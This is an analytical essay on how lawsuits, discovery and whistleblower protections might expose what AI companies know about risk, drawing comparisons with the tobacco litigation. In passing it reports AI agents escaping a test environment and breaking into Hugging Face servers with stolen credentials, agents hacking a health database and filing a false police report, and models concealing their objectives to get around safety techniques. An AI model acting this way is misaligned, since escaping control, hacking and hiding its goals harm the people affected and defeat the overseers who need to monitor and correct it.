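Trade secrets are a second barrier. An AI company's most valuable file is usually a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copied them could run the model, so the company has a serious security reason not to hand them to an opponent. Weights also can't be read like a memo, so an expert would have to run the model and test it, which takes computing power and usually the company's cooperation.

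In the dispute over training data, OpenAI let the Times examine the data on computers that the company had set up, so the plaintiffs' work depended on equipment their opponent controlled. In 2024 the Times accused OpenAI of destroying the results of the newspaper's searches. OpenAI replied that the Times had requested a change to one machine, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times only had to run its searches again. In its tobacco case, Minnesota had the documents moved to a warehouse run by a third party to avoid this sort of problem.

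Some of the court's own records are secret too. When Stein refused in August 2026 to let the Times add new claims against Microsoft, he cited passages that the public could not read. Bloomberg Industry Group, a news publisher, asked him in September to unseal those passages and 15 exhibits. PayAuthors' *Bloomberg Industry Group asks to intervene in the New York Times case* (2026) reports that OpenAI had justified the secrecy with general reasons, such as contract prices with Microsoft and details of its models. According to Bloomberg, the court had made no findings about individual documents. Microsoft opposed the request, but the Times and the other news plaintiffs did not. The parties' main request to seal the evidence for the September motions is not due until January 2027, so the public may see little more before then.

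### Subpoenas to critics and a suit over slowing down

AI companies can use discovery too. OpenAI says its lawyers established that the Times had deleted evidence of its own extensive use of OpenAI's models, and that nobody disputed this in court. In autumn 2026, OpenAI also showed that the plaintiffs' lawyers had cited a study without disclosing that they had paid for it, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. Both were ordinary, legitimate uses of the rules.

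OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit groups in 2025 are harder to defend. OpenAI was fighting Musk's suit at the time and suspected that he was behind some of its critics. The recipients included The Midas Project, a watchdog group, and Encode, a small organization that had worked on California's AI safety law. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees.

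OpenAI had some basis for asking Encode about Musk, because the group had filed a brief supporting his side. If Musk had secretly funded Encode, an apparently independent critic would have been working for a competitor. Encode denied that he had funded it. But OpenAI's request for messages with legislators about a state safety law had little to do with whether the company had misused a donation in its early years. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

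A subpoena can hurt a small nonprofit even if the group eventually hands over nothing, because it has to hire lawyers to object. The subpoena may also make former employees less willing to talk to the group.

An antitrust suit filed in September 2026 alleges that AI companies agreed to slow AI development. Such an agreement between competitors can break antitrust law, so the plaintiffs could ask for the companies' private communications with one another, as Minnesota's lawyers did with the cigarette makers. This could give them a way to obtain communications about safety.

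The tobacco companies had allegedly agreed to avoid learning about a danger, while the AI companies are accused of agreeing to respond to one. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the companies' reasons for wanting to slow down will be relevant, and they could have to produce internal assessments of the risks. Those assessments might not help the companies legally, because in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' association justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings unsafe.

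The companies have other defenses. Antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to regulate them, and several companies can publicly favor a slowdown without agreeing with each other to slow down. But the threat of discovery alone could discourage safety staff at rival companies from writing to each other about dangerous results, even when sharing them would be lawful.

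## State and family suits over chatbots

Publishers suing over copyright had little reason to ask OpenAI about safety, but state governments and bereaved families have much more, because they say that ChatGPT hurt people and that OpenAI misled the public about the danger. Their suits are the closest AI counterpart to the tobacco cases. All of them are at an early stage, so the best guide to where they might lead is the earlier litigation against social media companies, which involved similar claims.

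### The social media cases

In 2023, 33 states sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep children using them compulsively and had misled families about the risks. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications, obtained through discovery. Families and school districts brought thousands of related suits, many also against Google, TikTok and Snap.

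On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had become depressed and anxious after using social media compulsively as a child. It was the first time a jury had found social media apps to be defective products, according to This Was News' *News on March 26, 2026* (2026), a digest of NPR's report. The woman's lawyers had shown jurors internal documents suggesting that the companies knew their platforms were addictive. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and the companies appealed in July.

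Meta lost a separate trial in New Mexico the day before the Los Angeles verdict. It had to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators, and in August the court ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm.

The states' own trial opened in Oakland on August 18. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader, testified that the company's internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences far more often than it admitted in public, according to Michigan Public (2026). The tobacco suits exposed the same kind of gap between what companies knew and what they said. Lawyers also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about documents showing that Meta's lawyers had changed a report on teen safety. Meta had already lost its privilege over four documents in the District of Columbia because of this practice. Mosseri denied a cover-up, saying,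 "I'm not trying to encourage my team to hide anything," according to KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*.

Meta settled on August 26, in the trial's second week, without admitting wrongdoing. It will pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion. About $12 billion is guaranteed, and most of the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

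The settlement's conduct terms are unusually specific. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit and a midnight-to-6 a.m. block for users under 18, and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers and stop making misleading statements about its safety features.

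The states won less public disclosure. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, internal documents and communications, but will report to a committee of no more than six attorneys general's offices. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. The terms California announced do not include a public archive of the documents Meta produced. After the judge approved the deal, the court clerk canceled a September 8 deadline for filing exhibits, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. The public saw about a week of evidence from a trial that was due to last until October.

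The states had a good reason to settle with Meta. Their case relied on the argument that legal protections for online speech don't cover harmful design. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor interviewed in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), pointed out that the Supreme Court had never endorsed this argument, so Meta might have won everything on appeal. Families and school districts can still sue, and ComplexDiscovery thinks they may be able to demand the records that Meta creates for the auditor.

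### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the best-known family suit in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They accuse OpenAI of negligence and of selling a defective product without adequate warnings. OpenAI replied in court that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

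Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 pending suits against OpenAI by June 2026, and there were dozens by October. Many of the families' cases are now in a coordinated proceeding in California's state courts. Coordination lets one judge settle disputes over documents for all the families, but it also lets one strict protective order keep the same documents secret in every case.

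Florida began with a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Its attorney general alleged that ChatGPT had given advice on weapons, timing and location to the suspect in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI said the chatbot had only given factual answers available from public sources. Prosecutors subpoenaed the company's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and its complaint also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

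Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All eight had joined the Meta settlement seven weeks earlier. They have the same lawyers and their complaints share long passages, but each state filed in its own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later that month, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

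The eight states' main claim is that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by promising safety it did not deliver. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list the statements and measures that the states call misleading:

- The company described ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable.
- It rated the app as suitable for children of 12 or 13 and up.
- It pledged a larger share of its computing power to safety research and, the states say, didn't deliver it.
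- It presented itself as a nonprofit, a status the states say it has largely abandoned.

The states also say that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering and humanlike so that people would depend on it, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent. A proposed class action filed in federal court on October 13 includes a similar data claim.

Some of these statements would be easier to prove false than others. Courts often treat a word like "trustworthy" as sales talk that no reasonable customer takes literally. The pledge of computing power is specific enough to check against OpenAI's records, but few parents would have chosen a chatbot because of it. New York lost to ExxonMobil partly because it couldn't show that the statements it challenged had mattered to investors. The age rating is probably the strongest example, since it is specific and aimed at parents.

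The claim about the pledge may still be the most useful for discovery. If it stays in the case, the states can ask how much computing power the safety researchers requested and received, and what executives said when they turned a request down. The complaints also accuse OpenAI of releasing models without enough testing and of building agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that commit computer crimes. Iowa has a separate claim about how the company tests such agents. If a judge allowed these claims, files on dangerous capabilities would become relevant.

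Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). No tobacco plaintiff asked a court for a similar order. Nonprofits have since sued several AI companies to stop frontier development altogether. The states' request might fail even if their claims for penalties succeed.

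OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It said it wanted rules for the whole industry and conceded that "no system can be perfect". That concession makes it harder to catch OpenAI in a flat denial like the tobacco executives', so the states will need documents showing that the company knew its protections were less effective than it told parents.

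### Defenses that could end the suits before discovery

**Section 230.** Under this 1996 federal law, an online service can't be treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, which usually protects Facebook from liability for its users' posts. Social media plaintiffs got around it by suing over features such as endless scrolling, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let many of the states' claims go to trial on that basis. A chatbot's maker has a weaker defense because its own model writes the answers. The maker can argue that the model only recombines other people's text at a user's request, but courts have rejected Section 230 defenses for chatbots, according to Stan. Ron Wyden, who asked the tobacco executives about nicotine in 1994, co-wrote the law and has said that it doesn't cover tools like ChatGPT.

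The leading ruling on whether chatbot output is protected speech comes from a suit against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive a chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, and let most of the claims proceed. Another judge or an appeals court could disagree. The states' deception claims are safer from this defense because the Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising.

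Many companies' terms of service require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator, who usually allows much less discovery than a court and holds no public trial. A mother from Texas told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration. Minors can often cancel contracts, so some families can avoid it. States have a stronger argument, because the Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a worker's arbitration agreement did not bind a federal agency that had never signed it. The same reasoning should apply to state attorneys general.

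Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block a Colorado law on AI, arguing that it was too vague, restricted xAI's speech and regulated work done in other states. The Justice Department asked to join the suit on xAI's side. A magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, without deciding who was right. The suits against OpenAI are less vulnerable to such challenges because they rely mainly on general consumer laws that apply to every seller. The request to restrict self-improving models is more vulnerable because a court in Iowa or Montana would be controlling research done in California. A federal appeals court held in *Jones v. Google* (2022) that the federal law on children's data privacy does not preempt state claims over the same conduct.

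**Causation.** The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in the woman's struggles, so she did not have to show that it was the only cause. Families suing over chatbots have more specific evidence, because a transcript shows what the model told the person who died. But OpenAI says that Adam Raine had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and after a shooting it can blame the gunman. Judge Conway allowed Garcia to try to prove causation but did not decide that she had. States may avoid most of this problem if, like Massachusetts in its suit against ExxonMobil, they don't ask for damages.

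### Settling before the documents come out

Garcia's case got past the motion to dismiss, but it never reached a jury. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and no trial exhibits became public.

A private settlement can easily keep documents secret because it requires little from the court. The two sides agree on a payment and the plaintiff drops the case. The protective order usually stays in force, and it often requires the plaintiff's lawyers to return or destroy the documents they received. A company will often pay more for silence, and a family's lawyer has to put that offer to the client. Defendants can also settle the cases most likely to reveal something. In May 2026, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled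 the first federal school-district case before trial, although the companies had chosen it as the first to be heard, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026).

States are better placed than families to insist on publication, and the tobacco settlements show what to ask for. A useful settlement clause would require publication of everything the company produced in the suit, because jurors see only a small fraction of the files, and of everything it produces in later suits. It would let a special master review claims of privilege and confidentiality, which the Master Settlement Agreement did not. It would also send copies of the files and the company's indexes to an independent library, with money to maintain them, because the right of access to BAT's files at Guildford was of little use while BAT controlled the building.

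AI companies' files would need additional rules. Somebody would have to remove users' chat logs or strip out the identifying details. Some safety tests describe how to get a model to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and publishing those in full would be reckless. A special master could withhold the instructions but release the results, the dates, and the names of the executives who received the results. If the company alone decided what to withhold, it would have an excuse to hide almost any test it disliked.

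Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990 bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, including a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. It also makes agreements to conceal such a hazard unenforceable. OpenAI would surely dispute that ChatGPT fits the definition. If the court ruled that it does, Florida's case could become the hardest of the state suits to settle quietly.

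### How long it would take

Minnesota sued the tobacco companies in August 1994, and its lawyers received the 39,000 documents they had fought hardest for in April 1998, about 44 months later. AI changes much faster than cigarettes did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts tasks that a model completes half the time. At that rate:

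44 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 12 doublings

Twelve doublings multiply a quantity by about 4,000. That figure illustrates only the scale of the mismatch and isn't a forecast. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and a model's danger doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the software tasks it can handle.

A comparison with a past model is less speculative. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 44 months before METR published its estimate. A state that had sued in March 2023 and moved at Minnesota's pace would have received the key files in November 2026. Those files would have described a model that OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT a year and a half earlier.

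Old documents would still help to prove deception, as they did in Minnesota. But to order a company to make a current product safer, a judge would need to know about the models it is running now.

Some recent cases have moved faster than Minnesota's. The states' suit against Meta took about 34 months to reach trial, or roughly nine doublings at METR's rate, and Musk's suit against OpenAI took about 21 months, or roughly six. The eight states' cases could move as quickly if OpenAI doesn't delay them with a dispute over which court should hear them, as the oil companies did. At the pace of the Meta case, the first of the eight cases would reach trial in August 2029.

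## AI whistleblowers and the laws that protect them

The states suing OpenAI may wait years for its files, but an employee who has read them could describe them now. Few have done so in any detail. AI researchers who speak out can lose their jobs and a great deal of money, and American law protects whistleblowers who go to the government much better than those who go to the press.

### Contracts and equity

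Employees of AI companies normally sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal internal information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it is true and uses only public facts. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign one that lasted for life. Much of their pay was equity, a stake in the company that vested (became theirs) over several years. Those who refused to sign could lose even the equity that had already vested.

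Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, resigned that spring and refused to sign. He risked losing equity worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In May the news site Vox revealed the agreements, which also forbade people to disclose their existence. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and within days the company dropped its threat to do so. Even if Altman was right, the threat had probably kept people quiet.

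On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them broke no law. For example, former employees accused OpenAI that August of releasing GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures. Because those procedures aren't law, an employee who reported such a breach could not count on whistleblower laws for protection.

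The letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asked companies to set up an anonymous way to reach their boards, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. The criticism was fair, but the signatories' confidentiality agreements presumably covered many of the details that would have made the letter convincing.

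In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements with employees were illegal. They said the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for reporting. A commission rule forbids companies from hindering people who want to report possible violations of securities law. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The commission normally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders rarely learn what happens to such complaints.

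Trade-secret law also deters whistleblowers, because a company can sue a former employee who reveals valuable technical information. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in a sealed court filing, but not those disclosed to a reporter.

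### Dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts his side. Aschenbrenner had written a memo arguing that the company poorly protected its model weights and research secrets from foreign spies. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and he said human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

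In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove this was retaliation. Outsiders also can't rule out that the company had a good reason to fire her.

The best-documented dispute began after OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the end of September, OpenAI fired both of them and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

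OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), but it did not disclose the specific violations. On October 9 it said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

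The researchers had published their own account the day before, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company was still working out its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

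Balesni had been asking other AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI said it fired Wang for accessing an executive's email. The letter says the company gave her this access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, about models that would be harder to monitor.

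OpenAI says the researchers broke its rules, and the researchers say they followed the working norms of the time. Both could be true if the written rules were stricter than everyday practice. OpenAI could clear up part of this by publishing the rules it says they broke, which would reveal much less than publishing the information they shared. A lawsuit over the dismissals would also give the researchers' lawyers a right to see the company's records of its investigation, except for privileged material.

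Meanwhile, other employees have to guess what they may say to outsiders, and cautious ones will say less. The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how its staff may work with independent safety organizations.

### California's law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written partly to protect people in this position. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers, or use a contract or policy to prevent such reports.

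A covered employee is responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious incidents, according to the definitions on FindLaw. That could mean a small safety team or, on a broad reading, everyone who works on information security. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A risk is catastrophic only if it involves a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model would also have to bring the incident about by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

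The suicides that families blame on ChatGPT would not qualify, because they are separate incidents and fit none of the three categories. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition also excludes an attack directed by a human, whatever its scale.

California already protected any employee who reported a suspected legal violation to a government agency or a superior, and SB 53 created new violations to report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. If such a company publicly denied a catastrophic danger its own scientists had found, the law would protect any employee who had reasonable cause to believe this and reported it to the state attorney general. A Reynolds chemist who had read Claude Teague's 1953 survey had no comparable protection when the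 "Frank Statement" appeared.

Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate the problem. That list does not include METR or researchers at rival companies. Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees, but on the public facts SB 53 would not protect the communications they think got them fired. The law might help them if they had also reported a qualifying danger inside OpenAI and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired them anyway.

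That burden of proof is the most valuable part of the law, because the reasons for a dismissal are mostly in the employer's files. According to the text on FindLaw, a judge can also order a temporary halt to retaliation, taking into account how the case might frighten other employees. The judge can make the company pay a successful plaintiff's legal fees as well. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, while other violations of SB 53 can cost $1 million. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so any deterrent will have to come from employees' lawsuits.

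The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter. The law does not forbid companies from trying to identify that person. An employee may use the channel in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause". Somebody with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore be identified and have no protection from retaliation. LawAI criticizes the lack of confidentiality rules for reports to the state, though according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the attorney general must keep hotline callers' identities confidential during the initial review.

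According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments weakened the law. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower provisions. This is a serious omission because AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behavior.

### Other laws and the federal bill

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Expressly protects going public |
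|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered employees; any employee for violations of the act | Catastrophic risks and violations of the act | No |
| New York, general law | Employees and contractors, current and former | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | No |
| Illinois, general law | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | No |
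| EU, whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Violations of many EU laws, including the AI Act | In limited cases |
| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Violations of federal law, failures to respond to substantial dangers, and security lapses | No |

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section like California's, but the state's general whistleblower law partly makes up for this. According to LawAI, that law covers reports of a danger to even one person. An employee who wins a case under it can get reinstatement and back pay. Since 2025, Illinois has also protected employees who report public dangers. Both states' AI laws take effect at the start of 2027 and will give employees more violations to report.

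In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to violations of the act. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to do this can be a violation. A person can report to national authorities or to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. The directive bars retaliation and requires the employer to justify any punishment that follows a report. A confidentiality agreement can't override these protections. But the directive works through the national laws of the member states, so a researcher in San Francisco could report to the AI Office but would have little hope of a European court protecting their job.

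The directive also protects people who go public if they have already reported the problem and the authorities have not acted in time, usually within three months. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent. These protections come closest to what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted.

The United States has no federal law specific to AI whistleblowers. Six senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025. It would cover every employer in the field, not only frontier developers, and protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and superiors. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department had not decided within 180 days, ask for a jury trial in federal court. The remedies include reinstatement, twice the lost pay with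 interest, and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force the employee into arbitration first.

The bill would probably have helped Kokotajlo if he had gone to a regulator, because it also forbids retaliation against former employees. It would protect only "lawful" acts, however, so an employee who stole files to make a report might lose its protection. Twenty-two groups have endorsed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it in committee in July 2026.

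### Going to the press

Employees don't need these laws if they reveal no secrets. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI could become too powerful for people to control. The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and the speaker of New York's city council invited him to testify. But when a warning comes without documents, the public has to rely on the judgment of the person giving it, and prominent AI scientists had been giving similar warnings for years.

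Merrell Williams's copied memos were persuasive because readers could see what Brown & Williamson's own lawyer had written. An AI employee who copied internal test results and gave them to a newspaper would have little more statutory protection in the United States than Williams had. Most laws that protect AI whistleblowers also wouldn't cover an interview like Jeffrey Wigand's. Protection has improved more for employees who go to officials. Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele needed Philip Morris's permission before they told Congress about their rat experiments, whereas a frontier developer in California can't use a contract to stop a covered employee from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic risk.

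There are good reasons not to protect every leak. A file on how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous if published, and a regulator can read it without publishing it. But the regulator may do nothing. LawAI found that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives the companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change what they are doing.

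If the attorney general suspects a violation, a report could lead to a lawsuit and then to discovery. California's attorney general has already sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. If the case reaches discovery, the state's lawyers can question the people who investigated the attack, including those OpenAI has since fired. A confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from a subpoena. A judge could still seal the testimony, as the Mississippi judge sealed Wigand's deposition.

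## Whether AI companies conceal what they know

Minnesota's lawyers showed jurors memos that contradicted what cigarette makers had told smokers for forty years. Lawyers suing AI companies may find no such contradiction about the technology's worst danger, because several heads of frontier AI companies have already said in public that it could destroy humanity. If lawsuits discredited the tobacco industry by revealing a lie, they might not discredit AI executives who aren't lying about the danger.

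This argument holds up fairly well for extinction. It is much weaker for accidents, test results, lobbying and the harm that today's chatbots do.

### What the executives have said

Most of the statements below appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four nonprofits filed against five AI developers on November 12, 2026. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the May 2023 joint statement.

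| Date | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Elon Musk | Compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" |
| February 2015 | Sam Altman | Called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| 2015 | Sam Altman | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" |
| April 2023 | Elon Musk | AI has the potential for "civilization destruction" |
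| May 2023 | Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and others | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind | AI as capable as people could arrive by 2030 and might "permanently destroy humanity" |
| September 2025 | Dario Amodei | About a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |

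Some of these admissions are weaker than they look. Altman made the 2015 remarks while running a firm that invested in startups, before he and others founded OpenAI that December. Amodei's 25% includes outcomes short of extinction, such as a large biological attack. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25% and treats it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is a narrower claim. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has acknowledged only "many important concerns", including keeping control of superintelligence.

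The most formal admissions are in the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, published on October 26, 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they were aligned "may decline as a result". The models now do some of the company's safety research, so a misbehaving model could undermine the research meant to detect it.

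Liggett admitted only in 1997 that smoking causes cancer, and it did so to settle lawsuits. Anthropic was under no such pressure, though securities law required it to describe the risks to its business.

### Whether exposure needs a lie

Americans learned little new about smoking from the tobacco documents. The documents mainly exposed the companies' conduct, which would have looked bad even if they had always admitted that cigarettes kill. An AI company could likewise warn regularly that AI might cause human extinction and still be discredited by a memo showing that managers overruled a safety team to meet a launch date.

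The tobacco companies' lie about the danger mattered more in court, where Minnesota's fraud claim helped open decades of company files. Plaintiffs who accept that an AI company has been honest about the danger need a different claim to get the same kind of files.

### A suit that quotes the defendants against themselves

The November 12 complaint is an attempt at such a claim. Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, who, as New Jersey's attorney general, sued oil companies over climate change.

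Unlike tobacco plaintiffs, who told juries that the companies were lying, these plaintiffs say the AI executives' warnings are true. After summarizing the warnings, they write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the plaintiffs rely mainly on "unlawful" and "unfair", so they don't have to show that anybody was deceived. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

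- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs argue that these practices create a public nuisance, the same claim Boulder made against oil companies. They say the nuisance has already begun, citing incidents in which AI agents entered an Australian government health database and sent the Philadelphia police a false report.

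Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits claim they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In 2023, California's supreme court accepted this kind of loss in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna.

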